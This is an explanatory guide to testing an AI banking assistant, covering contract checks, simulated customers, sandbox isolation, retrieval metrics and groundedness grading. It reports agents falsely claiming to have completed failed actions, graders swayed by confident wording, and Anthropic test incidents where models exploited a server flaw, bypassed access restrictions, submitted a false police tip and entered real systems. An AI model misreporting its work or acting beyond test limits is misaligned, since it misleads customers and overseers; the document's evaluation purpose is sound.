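Programmers often use a measure with a similar name, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a program that can try several solutions and keep one that passes its tests. But if an AI service cancels a customer's credit card by mistake, it doesn't help the customer that three other attempts would have gone well.

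### Failures reported as successes

Contract checks are especially useful when an agent reports a success that didn't happen, because the customer stops worrying about the card and nobody at the bank has a reason to look at the case. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success* and measures it in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

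The benchmark's code had already identified 1,730 failures by checking the final state. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and those such as "I cannot" or "unable to process" as an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

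| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

About 6% of all runs therefore ended in a false success. The share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

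A person who read 200 of the runs with clear labels agreed with 91.5% of the labels. However, the phrases show only that a failed run ended with a claim of success. An agent that cancelled card 9052 and wrote "your card has been cancelled" would count, and so might one that did half the job and truthfully reported that half. The 616 cases may include some in which the agent did what it reported but should have done something else. These cases still leave the customer with the wrong impression, but they need a different fix from false reports.

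The telecom tasks are the only ones in which the customer can also act, for example by changing a phone setting and seeing whether the connection returns. Advani hypothesizes that an agent is less likely to end with a false claim if the customer can immediately check it, but the evidence is limited to this one set of tasks, which contains just 15 false successes.

Advani also tested whether model graders could detect false successes by reading transcripts. Five models judged a sample of runs, and each gave a confidence score that the agent had completed the task. Advani reports their performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a grader gives two false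 successes suspicion scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two real successes scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The best grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640, and the other four peaked between 0.538 and 0.573. Telling the graders to use a checklist or review the conversation turn by turn made little difference. Even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, Sonnet reached only 0.632. The transcripts included the tool calls and their results, so a lack of information doesn't explain the poor scores.

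The agents' confident wording appears to be the main explanation. Three of the graders rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet got its best score when Advani removed the closing message. A bank that used such a grader to compare services would penalise the one that told customers about its failures.

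All five graders date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest was also the strongest, so current models may do considerably better. The bank can easily test its own grader, because code that compares final states can produce the correct answers for as many test runs as the bank needs.

A second experiment avoided sorting cases by their wording. In AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. The figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded a failure, and the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Model graders that read the sequence of actions did little better than guessing here too, with a best AUROC of 0.537.

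Simple statistical classifiers did much better than the model graders. One that used only the words and word pairs in the text reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks not seen in training. If people could review 10% of the runs, this classifier would find 72% of the false successes, while the best model grader would find 13%. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to 0.69 or less when it was moved between airline and shop tasks without new examples.

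Advani recommends such classifiers for choosing which conversations people should review, and direct checks against the system's records where more is at stake. The bank can make those direct checks with its write log. The truthful-report rule checks only whether the closing message matches the log, so the bank can apply it without knowing the right outcome. This means the bank can use the rule on real conversations after launch as well as on test cases. The rule would catch a service that announced a cancellation it had never made, but not one that accurately reported cancelling the wrong card.

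### Simulated customers and isolated systems

Running every test case several times requires a customer who can repeat the same request, such as reporting a lost card. τ-bench uses a language model for this role. Much like a real customer, the model sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. Its wording varies between runs, so the repeated trials also test whether the agent can handle the same request phrased in different ways.

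Simulated customers make mistakes too. Sierra's researchers tried four ways of prompting them and read 50 failed airline runs for each. The simulated customer had caused the failure in no more than 4% of them. This suggests that few of the failures were unfair to the agent, but reading only failures can't show how many runs passed because the customer made the task too easy. A simulated customer might do this by volunteering the card number or agreeing to everything.

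The bank can also write contract checks for the simulated customer. The lost-card customer must not mention the credit card unless the service asks, and must not agree to the cancellation before hearing that it is permanent. The bank should discard and repeat any run in which the customer breaks these rules, whether the service passed or failed. Discarding only the failures would inflate the service's score.

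A test also needs its own copy of every system that the agent can change. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some tests that ran on the live internet. Anthropic's models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

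In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't discover the incident until September 28. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

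Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic deliberately gave some of the tests under review internet access so that it could grade Claude on real tasks. Rijo adds that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so nobody outside can estimate how common such actions are. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

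In other tests, the evaluators thought the system was isolated when it was not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of runs that had internet access.

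The invented bank should therefore test its isolation before it tests the service. A short program can try to reach an outside website, the real card system and the real mail server from the same machine the agent will use. If any attempt succeeds, the tests don't start. Monitoring during the run provides a second defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

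In the isolated system, the customers are fictional, messages go to a file instead of an inbox, and the agent's passwords don't work anywhere else. The copied card system should sometimes fail or respond slowly, as the real one does. If every call succeeded, the bank wouldn't learn whether its service reports a cancellation after a failed call.

### What contract checks miss

A contract covers only what its authors thought to include. The instructions for the Philadelphia test told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny notes that they did not forbid submitting forms. Claude left the name and contact fields empty on its false murder tip, and code that checked for logins, new accounts, personal data and purchases would have passed the run. A person would have to judge whether the tip was "destructive", though most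 people would know that sending one is wrong even without a rule against it.

The bank could reduce this problem by listing what the service may do and forbidding everything else, as in the lost-card case. Even then, the service could use a permitted action badly. It might read six years of payment records to answer a question about yesterday, or ask someone who has just been robbed to confirm the same detail four times.

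The rule can also be wrong. A contract that requires exactly one cancellation works for a customer who has lost one card, but it fails a service that correctly cancels both cards for a customer who has lost a wallet with two. This mistake is fairly easy to find because good runs keep failing. A rule that is too loose or out of date is harder to notice. If the bank starts requiring a second identity check for cancellations and nobody updates the contract, the service can pass every test while breaking the new policy. Repeating the test won't help, since the code will return the same wrong result each time.

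Finally, content can have the right form and still be false. The tool for cancelling cards accepts both "lost" and "stolen" as reasons. If the service enters "lost" for a customer who described a theft, the entry is valid, but the bank may never open a fraud case. A test case with a known answer would catch this error, but a format check on a real conversation would not. Similarly, "customer needs help" is enough to fill the required summary field in a handoff note. Code can also confirm that an answer cites an existing policy page, but not that the page supports the answer.

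## Testing whether the right documents were found

A document can support an answer only if the service found it, so the bank tests the search before it tests how the model used the results. To measure how much a perfect search would help, Shi and colleagues gave agents the exact documents they needed. To measure the real search, the bank needs a list of the documents each case requires, which it can compare with what the service retrieved.

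### Recall, precision and rank

Suppose a customer of the invented bank writes from Lisbon: "I lost my debit card on a tram. Can you send a new one to my hotel, and what will it cost?" The customer opened the account six weeks ago. A correct answer needs five documents, and the service reads the first eight search results.

| Rank | Document | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost-card policy | Yes |
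| 2 | Replacement-card page | Yes |
| 3 | Using a card abroad | No, adds nothing to the answer |
| 4 | Courier deliveries abroad | Yes |
| 5 | Replacement cards for business accounts | No, wrong kind of customer |
| 6 | Staff guide to false lost-card reports | No, staff only |
| 7 | Table of charges | Yes |
| 8 | Replacement-card page, last year's version | No, out of date |
| 23 | Rules for new accounts | Yes |

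*Recall at k* is the share of the needed documents that appear in the first k results. Here the first 8 results include 4 of the 5 needed documents, so recall at 8 is 80%. *Precision at k* is the share of the first k results that are needed, so precision at 8 is 4/8, or 50%. When recall is low, the model is missing information it needs, and when precision is low, its input includes many pages it doesn't need.

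Neither figure changes if the eight results are shuffled. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does take order into account. In its simplest form, each needed document at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the score, which is then divided by the score of a perfect ranking. The documents at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7 give a score of 1 + 0.63 + 0.43 + 0.33 = 2.39. A perfect ranking, with all five needed documents at the top, scores 2.95, so nDCG at 8 is 0.81. If the same four documents had come at ranks 5 to 8, nDCG would have been 0.47.

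### When 80% recall gives the wrong answer

The four documents the service found cover cancelling the card, ordering a new one, courier delivery abroad and the courier's charge. The service tells the customer that the bank can send a new card abroad, and quotes the charge. But it did not find the rules for new accounts, under which, for the first 90 days, the bank sends cards only to the address on file. The correct answer is no, even though the service has a source for everything it said.

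The missing document ranks low because it doesn't mention trams, hotels or lost cards, and most search systems rank documents by how closely they resemble the request. *CA-RAG* (2026) reports a similar failure with data-protection rules, where standard retrieval often found the general policy on sharing data but missed the safeguards attached to it.

*FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The task is to explain why a company's payment records and bank records disagree. Ghawate planted the faults in invented accounts, and so knew which records each explanation required. A search by similarity of meaning returned 40 records per case and found 0.8% of the required ones on average. A search that followed recorded links between transactions found 77.7% while returning about half as many records. The same model diagnosed 2% of 439 cases correctly with the similarity search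 and 72% with the search that followed links. The similarity search was basic, and Ghawate expects that also matching exact identifiers would have helped.

Even the linked search found every required record in only 36.4% of cases. Average recall is a poor guide to how often this happens. If every case needs five documents and average recall is 80%, the service might find all five in 80% of cases and none in the rest, or it might find four in every case and never the complete set. The bank should therefore report *complete recall*, the share of cases in which the service found everything it needed. Counting cases with at least one useful document is far too lenient. *AstroGenesis* (2026), a research assistant for astrophysics, retrieved a relevant main source for about four fifths of questions but only about a third of the full evidence.

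A correct answer doesn't prove that the search worked. Ghawate counted 254 correct diagnoses that the model reached without all the evidence the benchmark required. Some may have been good guesses, and some of the "required" records may not have been necessary.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the law of evidence between relevance, which is a property of one item, and sufficiency, which is a property of the whole set. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks how many days a camera accessory took to arrive. The search finds the order of February 5 and several other notes about photography, but not the arrival on February 10, so the system cannot derive the answer of five days from the results, however good its reasoning.

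*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of documents as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. A model can judge this without an answer key, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. But the four Lisbon documents support a plausible "yes", so they could count as sufficient under this definition. Li and colleagues ask whether the *correct* answer can be worked out from the set. That requires an answer key, which the bank has for its test cases but not for live conversations.

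### Current, applicable and permitted

Someone who checked only whether each result was on the right subject might mark all eight Lisbon results as relevant and report 100% precision. A document also has to be current, apply to this customer, and be one the service is allowed to show.

*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) tested document retrieval with 240 questions and 80 invented company policies, each in a current and a superseded version. The search ranked the required document first for 89.6% of questions when it took each document's status and year into account, and for 48.3% when it did not.

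Shams also gave nine models evidence from the wrong user session. The right evidence was missing, so no run could succeed. In 77.6% of 2,160 runs, the model gave a wrong answer that the retrieved documents supported. In one case, a model answered 30 days when the correct answer was 45. A check that only compared the answer with the retrieved documents would have passed these runs.

Policies for different groups often share wording, which makes the wrong one easy to retrieve. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that a search over AI policies occasionally returned passages from the wrong country for this reason.

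If each document has labels for its dates, products, type of customer and audience, code can compare them with the customer's record on every run. Three of the four conditions then become contract checks, and only sufficiency still needs judgement. This depends on the labels being correct. When Shams restricted the search to documents labelled with the correct business area, the search ranked the required document first for 95.4% of questions, but it did so for none when the labels were corrupted.

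### Labelling the needed documents

Someone who knows the policies should first write the correct answer, then break it into the facts it depends on and list every document that states each fact. If labellers judge only the documents that the current search returns, they will never label the ones it always misses, so measured recall will be too high. *AstroGenesis* gives a similar warning about its own results, because its assessors judged a limited pool of papers.

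Listing documents by fact also handles cases where more than one set of documents is enough. If the courier page also states the delivery charge, the bank should count that fact as found when the service retrieves either that page or the table of charges. A case is complete when the service has retrieved at least one source for every fact.

The bank can test its labels by giving a model only the labelled documents and checking that it answers correctly, then removing them one at a time and checking that it fails. *CoverSynth* (2026) uses such tests and notes that a document looks unnecessary when another contains the same evidence, because the model can still answer without it. The model may also fail with the full set even when the labels are right, so a person has to check those failures. On one set of technical questions written by people, the model answered only 61% correctly from the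 labelled evidence.

Labels can miss relevant passages even when an expert has checked them. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested a system that answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. A model drafted 100 questions with answers and labelled evidence, and a professor with 30 years' experience checked every item. The researchers later took 20 answers that were more complete than a simpler system's and split them into 195 claims. Labelled passages supported 24% of the claims, and other retrieved passages supported 55%. One person did this audit with a model's help, so the shares are rough, but they suggest that recall measured against the labels considerably understated how much useful evidence the system had found.

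Labellers often use grades rather than yes or no. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations backed by the US standards agency NIST, models split each request into smaller questions, people review and edit the list, and assessors use it to grade each passage from 0 to 4. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives a passage 2 if it deals with one of the smaller questions, 3 for two or three, and 4 for four or more. The cut-off for "relevant" has a large effect on the measured success rate. *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for university policies, had a relevant passage in its top ten for 98.9% of questions under its main definition, but for only 13.3% when a passage had to answer the question exhaustively. Its developers attribute the drop to a shortage of such passages.

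Grading passages separately can't show whether they answer the question together, because two passages that each score 3 may contain the same information. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) also grades the whole set from 0 to 4 on whether it covers every key point and whether a reader could answer the question from it alone.

### Labels made by models

Labelling thousands of passages by hand is slow, which makes models an attractive substitute. At TREC 2025, NIST's assessors and a group of models labelled the same results for 22 requests. The two sets of labels produced similar overall rankings of the competing search systems but agreed less on individual requests.

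Other studies fit this pattern. *TRUE* (2025) compared individual labels and found only moderate agreement with people, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. Some researchers report correlations of 0.8 or more between system rankings based on human and model labels, while others argue that models miss distinctions that people make and can't fully replace them. Agreement also varied by measure in earlier work summarised by *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), where model labels gave similar rankings to human ones on nDCG, but not on precision or recall at 10.

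These findings are compatible, because many labelling mistakes can cancel out in an average over questions, provided they don't favour one system. The bank can reasonably use model labels to choose between two search systems, but it shouldn't rely on them to decide whether the service had the rules for new accounts in the Lisbon case, because one wrong label there changes the verdict.

### Comparing results of different lengths

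Recall at 5 is a poor way to compare a system that returns five paragraphs with one that returns five long extracts. Khoeurn and colleagues had this problem when they compared their own system, MARO, with LightRAG, a published system whose text chunks were each about 11 times as long as a MARO passage. They therefore also measured how much of the labelled evidence each system returned within the same number of characters, giving no credit for a passage that the limit cut off.

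| Share of labelled evidence found | MARO | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 results | 48.1% | 14.7% |
| First 3,000 characters | 51.7% | 29.1% |
| First 10,000 characters | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| No limit | 56.0% | 59.4% |

LightRAG found slightly more of the evidence than MARO, although its recall at 5 makes it appear to miss most of it. The evidence LightRAG found was spread over an average of 19,182 characters, compared with 3,393 for MARO. Engineers would address this with better ranking or shorter extracts, whereas missing evidence would call for a better search. The bank should compare systems at the amount of text it plans to give the model, and at one or two other limits in case their ranking changes.

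### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent may search a dozen times before it answers, so measuring only its first search would understate what it found. In a test by Li and colleagues on 200 questions about long conversations, the initial selection contained all the labelled evidence for 40.5% of questions. Three further searches raised this to 63.0%. A variant that made about six searches by different routes reached 62.0%, so extra searching doesn't always help.

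For an agent, the bank should calculate recall from all the document text that entered the model's context during the run, counting each document once. A title in a list of search results doesn't count, because the agent may not open the document. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) studies agents that call a search tool and then answer without opening the results. Text that the software cut off doesn't count either. MARO shortens each passage to 1,400 characters before writing its answer, so an exception at the end of a long page could be lost.

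The bank also needs to know when the agent found each document. Suppose the agent finds four of the five Lisbon documents, orders a card to the hotel, and then finds the fifth, the rules for new accounts, while looking up delivery times. Recall over the whole run is 100%, but it was 80% when the agent placed the order. The bank should therefore record recall at each tool call that changes something, as well as at the end. It should also record the total amount of text retrieved, since an agent could get perfect recall by reading the entire library.

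### Damaging the evidence on purpose

Real document libraries have gaps, outdated pages and contradictions. To test how these problems affect the service, the bank can take a case the service handles reliably, damage one document, and run the case again.

| Change in the Lisbon case | What the bank looks for |
|---|---|
| Remove the rules for new accounts, but leave a reference to them on the courier page | Does the service notice that it can't open them? |
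| Replace the courier page with last year's version, clearly dated | Does it look for a newer one? |
| Add a second page with a different courier charge | Does it notice the conflict or just pick a figure? |

Without the reference on the courier page, the service could not detect that a rule was missing, and the test would be unfair. For each damaged case, the bank records whether any later step detected the problem and whether the service found better evidence, declined, or went ahead anyway. The bank also runs the undamaged case to check whether the service raises false alarms.

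*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026), published in August, reports an experiment using 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had an intact version and three damaged versions, one compressed so that details were lost, one missing some items, and one containing conflicts. For each version, one model, GLM-5.2, made a decision, audited it, and then handled the case as an escalation, for a total of 720 planned calls.

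When the evidence was damaged, the audit stage reported the damage in all 141 of its outputs that software could read, but the escalation stage recovered in none of its 112. Outputs passed the format check more often when the evidence was damaged, so a bank that monitored only the format would have thought the service was improving. At the decision stage, software could read 51% of outputs with intact evidence and 85% with compressed evidence, but none of the decisions based on compressed evidence counted as a success.

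The result is weaker than those round numbers suggest. Rahman took "success" and "recovery" from fields the model filled in itself, with no human check, and ran the experiment once. About half of the outputs were unreadable even with intact evidence, which left plenty of room for improvement in format. The study didn't include outdated documents or test whether another search would have restored what was missing. A later step can't recover a detail missing from everything it receives, so the step that detects a problem should have a way to fetch more evidence.

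In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a wider range of material. They took 491 real queries from company logs in China, covering fields such as medicine, law and finance, and built 983 cases with imperfect search results. The results included irrelevant documents in 447 cases, lacked necessary information in 227, and contradicted one another in 309.

| Problem | Measure | Best model | Weakest reported |
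|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Declined to answer | 42.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.6% (Qwen3-30B-Instruct) |
| Contradictions | Recognised the conflict | 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1) | 18.5% (GPT-4.1) |

A model can be good at declining when information is missing but poor at recognising conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 was best at the first but came tenth of 13 at the second, with 26.9%. The bank therefore has to test each kind of damage separately.

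On the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model followed 83.8% of its instructions, such as citing sources or using a certain format, but followed all of them in only 26.8% of answers. The number of instructions explains most of this gap. Each query had about eight, and if failures were independent, a model that followed each instruction 83.8% of the time would follow all eight in about 24% of answers (0.838⁸). Miao and colleagues instead treat the gap as a failure to coordinate several demands.

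The researchers constructed about 95% of the information gaps and 91% of the conflicts, because few occurred naturally in the logs. The models recognised constructed conflicts about as often as the 27 natural ones, which is reassuring, but the logs contained only 12 natural gaps. A model did much of the grading, and its grades matched expert labels 88% of the time on a sample of 150. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

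Cases with explicit instructions for handling conflicts had higher recognition rates in all 13 models. Instructions about missing information made a clear difference in only two. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the cases may have contributed. Still, they plausibly attribute the result to contradictions being visible in the documents, whereas spotting a gap requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient. For the Lisbon case, an instruction such as "check for exceptions" may therefore help less than code that retrieves the new-account rules whenever an account is less than 90 days old.

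## Scoring whether the answer follows from the documents

A service can find every document it needs and still make a claim that none of them supports. Suppose a customer asks the invented bank what happens after losing a debit card. The service retrieves the lost-card policy, the replacement-card page and the table of charges, and replies: "Cancelling the card is permanent. We'll send a new one to your address on file, and it takes up to five working days. There's normally a charge, but we waive it the first time you lose a card." The bank doesn't actually waive the charge for a first lost card.

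### Four steps to a score

To check groundedness, a grader splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence for each one, labels each claim as supported by, contradicted by or absent from the evidence, and then combines the labels.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling is permanent | Lost-card policy | Supported |
| The new card goes to the address on file | Replacement-card page | Supported |
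| The new card takes up to five working days | Replacement-card page | Supported |
| A replacement normally carries a charge | Table of charges | Supported |
| The bank waives the charge for a first loss | None | Absent |

The documents support four of the five claims, so the answer scores 80%. This share is called *faithfulness* in RAGAS, a widely used set of measures for document-based services (Commey, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026). The answer is unacceptable despite its score, because the customer will order a card expecting to pay nothing, and the bank will have to either charge for it or honour a promise it never approved.

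*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) automates the four steps with small models. A language model first copies out the claims word for word, so that it can't correct any mistakes in them. But a copied claim may contain a pronoun without the noun it refers to. For example, a grader can't check "It takes up to five working days" without knowing that "it" is the new card. Lost references of this kind are the method's main bottleneck.

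The method splits the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, and compares each claim with all 31 pieces, because the support may be in one sentence or spread over a page. The comparison uses an *entailment model*, a small language model trained to predict whether one text follows from another. For each piece, the model estimates the probability that the piece supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts the claim. The claim's score is the highest support probability minus the highest contradiction probability. A well-supported claim scores close to 1, a contradicted one scores below zero, and one that the source doesn't mention scores about zero.

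Oukelmoun and colleagues tested this on news summaries that people had already labelled. When the entailment model judged each summary as a whole, it caught 52% of the unfaithful ones. The full method caught 96% to 100%, depending on which model extracted the claims, but only around 60% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful, down from 83%. Splitting the summaries into claims may not explain the whole gain, because the method also divided up the source.

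Labelling a claim is harder when evidence is missing than when the evidence contradicts it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, along with the full text of each decision. The models wrongly accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it contained no evidence on. The second rate ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

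The bank's documents don't mention the invented waiver, so a grader is more likely to miss it than a claim that contradicts them. The bank can make the waiver easier to catch by ending its table of charges with "There are no exceptions to these charges", which the waiver would contradict.

### Combining the labels

With a simple average, a service can raise its score by padding its answer. Adding five more supported claims would raise this answer's score from 80% to 90%, but the customer would still expect a free card.

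*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) shows how scoring by the percentage of supported claims can distort a comparison. It tested four systems that answer questions about long previous conversations. The source supported 92.5% of one system's claims and 89.6% of another's, but 17.7% of the first system's answers contradicted the source, compared with 4.6% of the second's. The first system made about twice as many claims per answer, so each answer had more chances to contain an error, and each error had less effect on the percentage of supported claims.

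The alternative is to fail an answer if any claim fails. This suits the waiver, but it makes the result very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If a grader rejects 5% of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of perfect answers with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

As a compromise, Oukelmoun and colleagues fail any answer containing a claim that scores zero or less. Otherwise, they take the geometric mean of the claim scores (the nth root of the product of n scores), which a single low score pulls down sharply, and fail the answer if the result is below 0.5. Suppose the four supported claims in the bank's answer score 0.9 each and the waiver scores 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.72, but the geometric mean is 0.42, so the answer fails. But with nine supported claims and the same waiver, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the answer passes. The method reliably catches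 contradictions, but it can miss an invented claim in a long answer if most of the other claims are supported.

The strict rule therefore works better if the bank applies it only to *material* claims, meaning those a customer might act on. The waiver is material, so the answer fails. The bank can still record the 80% to follow trends, but a high percentage doesn't turn a fail into a pass.

People also tend to average when they judge a whole text. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries in which a summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is. On two of them, the human labels matched the average of a model's sentence-by-sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule, for all five models tested. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The researchers rechecked 78 sentences that all five models had rejected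 in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A bank that asks its reviewers "Is this answer faithful?" may get the same leniency, so it should ask for a label on each claim.

### Grounded, true, relevant and complete

A fully grounded answer can still be wrong or useless, and an ungrounded one can be correct.

| The service's answer | Grounded? | True, relevant and complete? |
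|---|---|---|
| "Your direct debits will continue after we cancel the card", when no retrieved page mentions direct debits | No | Yes |
| The replacement charge, taken from last year's page | Yes | Not true |
| How to choose a new card design, when the customer asked how to report a theft | Yes | Not relevant |
| "You can freeze your card in the app", when the customer left it on a bus | Yes | Not complete, because a freeze is only for a card the customer expects to find |

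The direct-debit answer is *correct but unsupported*. The model probably relied on its training, where it would have learned that direct debits are tied to the account, not the card. Commey gives a simpler example, in which a system retrieves a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet* and correctly answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*.

A correct answer that the documents don't support still loses marks, because the customer has no source to check and the service would give the same answer if the bank changed its rules. Commey suggests running the question with and without the documents, because an identical answer may mean that the model isn't using them, or that its training data already contained the same information. A clearer test is to change "five working days" to "seven" in a copy of the page and see whether the answer changes. If the service often gives correct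 but unsupported answers about direct debits, the best fix is probably to add a page on them to the library, since customers need that information.

*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of legal question answering, scores the same claims against both a reference answer and the documents. The bank can do the same with its test cases. A correct claim that the documents don't support suggests a gap in the library or the search, while a supported claim that conflicts with the reference answer suggests that the page is outdated or doesn't apply. In live conversations, the bank can measure only groundedness.

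Neither score is enough to catch the freeze answer, because its only claim is true and supported. The grader also has to compare the answer with the test case's list of what the customer must be told.

### Criteria for the bank's grader

General instructions leave too much undecided. For example, the citation prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a source if it supports "some key points" of a statement. Under that rule, the table of charges would be accepted as a source for "There's normally a charge, but we waive it the first time you lose a card", because it supports the first half.

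General measures can also be too strict. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested RAGAS on 20 answers to questions that the supplied documents only partly covered. RAGAS marked down every answer, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so a service would have lost marks for admitting a gap.

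Graders seem to do better with more specific instructions. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) improved a groundedness grader for audio models in stages, and adding criteria written for each question brought the largest gain in agreement with people. For the bank, the criteria might look like this.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which claims are material? | Claims about money, deadlines, eligibility, security, or anything the bank has done or will do |
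| Which source prevails in a conflict? | The customer's record, for facts about the customer. Among policies, the current one over an older one, and a specific rule over a general one. If two current pages still conflict, neither is enough to support the claim. |
| What is a fair paraphrase? | One that keeps the meaning and every condition. "Up to five working days" can become "within five working days", but not "on Friday". |
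| Which omissions mislead? | Any missing condition that could change what the customer does, such as the fact that cancelling is permanent |
| How do tool results count? | A successful result supports a claim about that record at that time. An error, a call with no result, or the service's own earlier message is not evidence that an action succeeded. Correct arithmetic on a result counts as supported. |

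The rule on sources has to cover who is speaking as well as the date. In Demir and Canbaz's test, models were worst at detecting contradicted claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. They classified 86% of these claims correctly, compared with 97% of claims that changed a condition. A bank's library also contains text that a model could attribute to the wrong speaker, such as a training page that quotes a customer's mistaken belief about charges.

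Tool results need their own rule because many of the service's claims are about the customer rather than policy. The truthful-report rule already compares claimed actions with the write log, but support for claims about other records also depends on when the service read them. If the service reads a balance and then makes a payment, the earlier result no longer supports a claim about the current balance.

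Mohammadi gave two models reference material that answered only some parts of each question. When the models weren't told to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and admit any gaps reduced these figures to 0% and 6%, respectively.

Most of the remaining errors overstated the source material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no". At the bank, "we may charge for courier delivery" could become "we charge for courier delivery". Under Mohammadi's rules, a claim that drops a qualifier is unsupported, and a claim isn't supported just because it is true or the model hedged it. These cases were hard for both Mohammadi and the grader to judge. The test had only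 30 cases and one human labeller.

An instruction that improves results on one test can worsen them on another. When Commey appended a set of general rules to each request, Qwen 2.5 7B passed nine of 30 document-based tests, down from 26. Code graded these tests by looking for citations and expected terms, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented more. The bank should still rescore its answers whenever it changes the service's instructions.

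Criteria also have to settle questions that careful people disagree on. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 sets of claims and found that 159 were ambiguous and another 117 had the wrong label. The most common cause of ambiguity was missing context, followed by vague wording, background knowledge and rounding. In one example, the question was whether "Red Devils" and "United" were the same football club.

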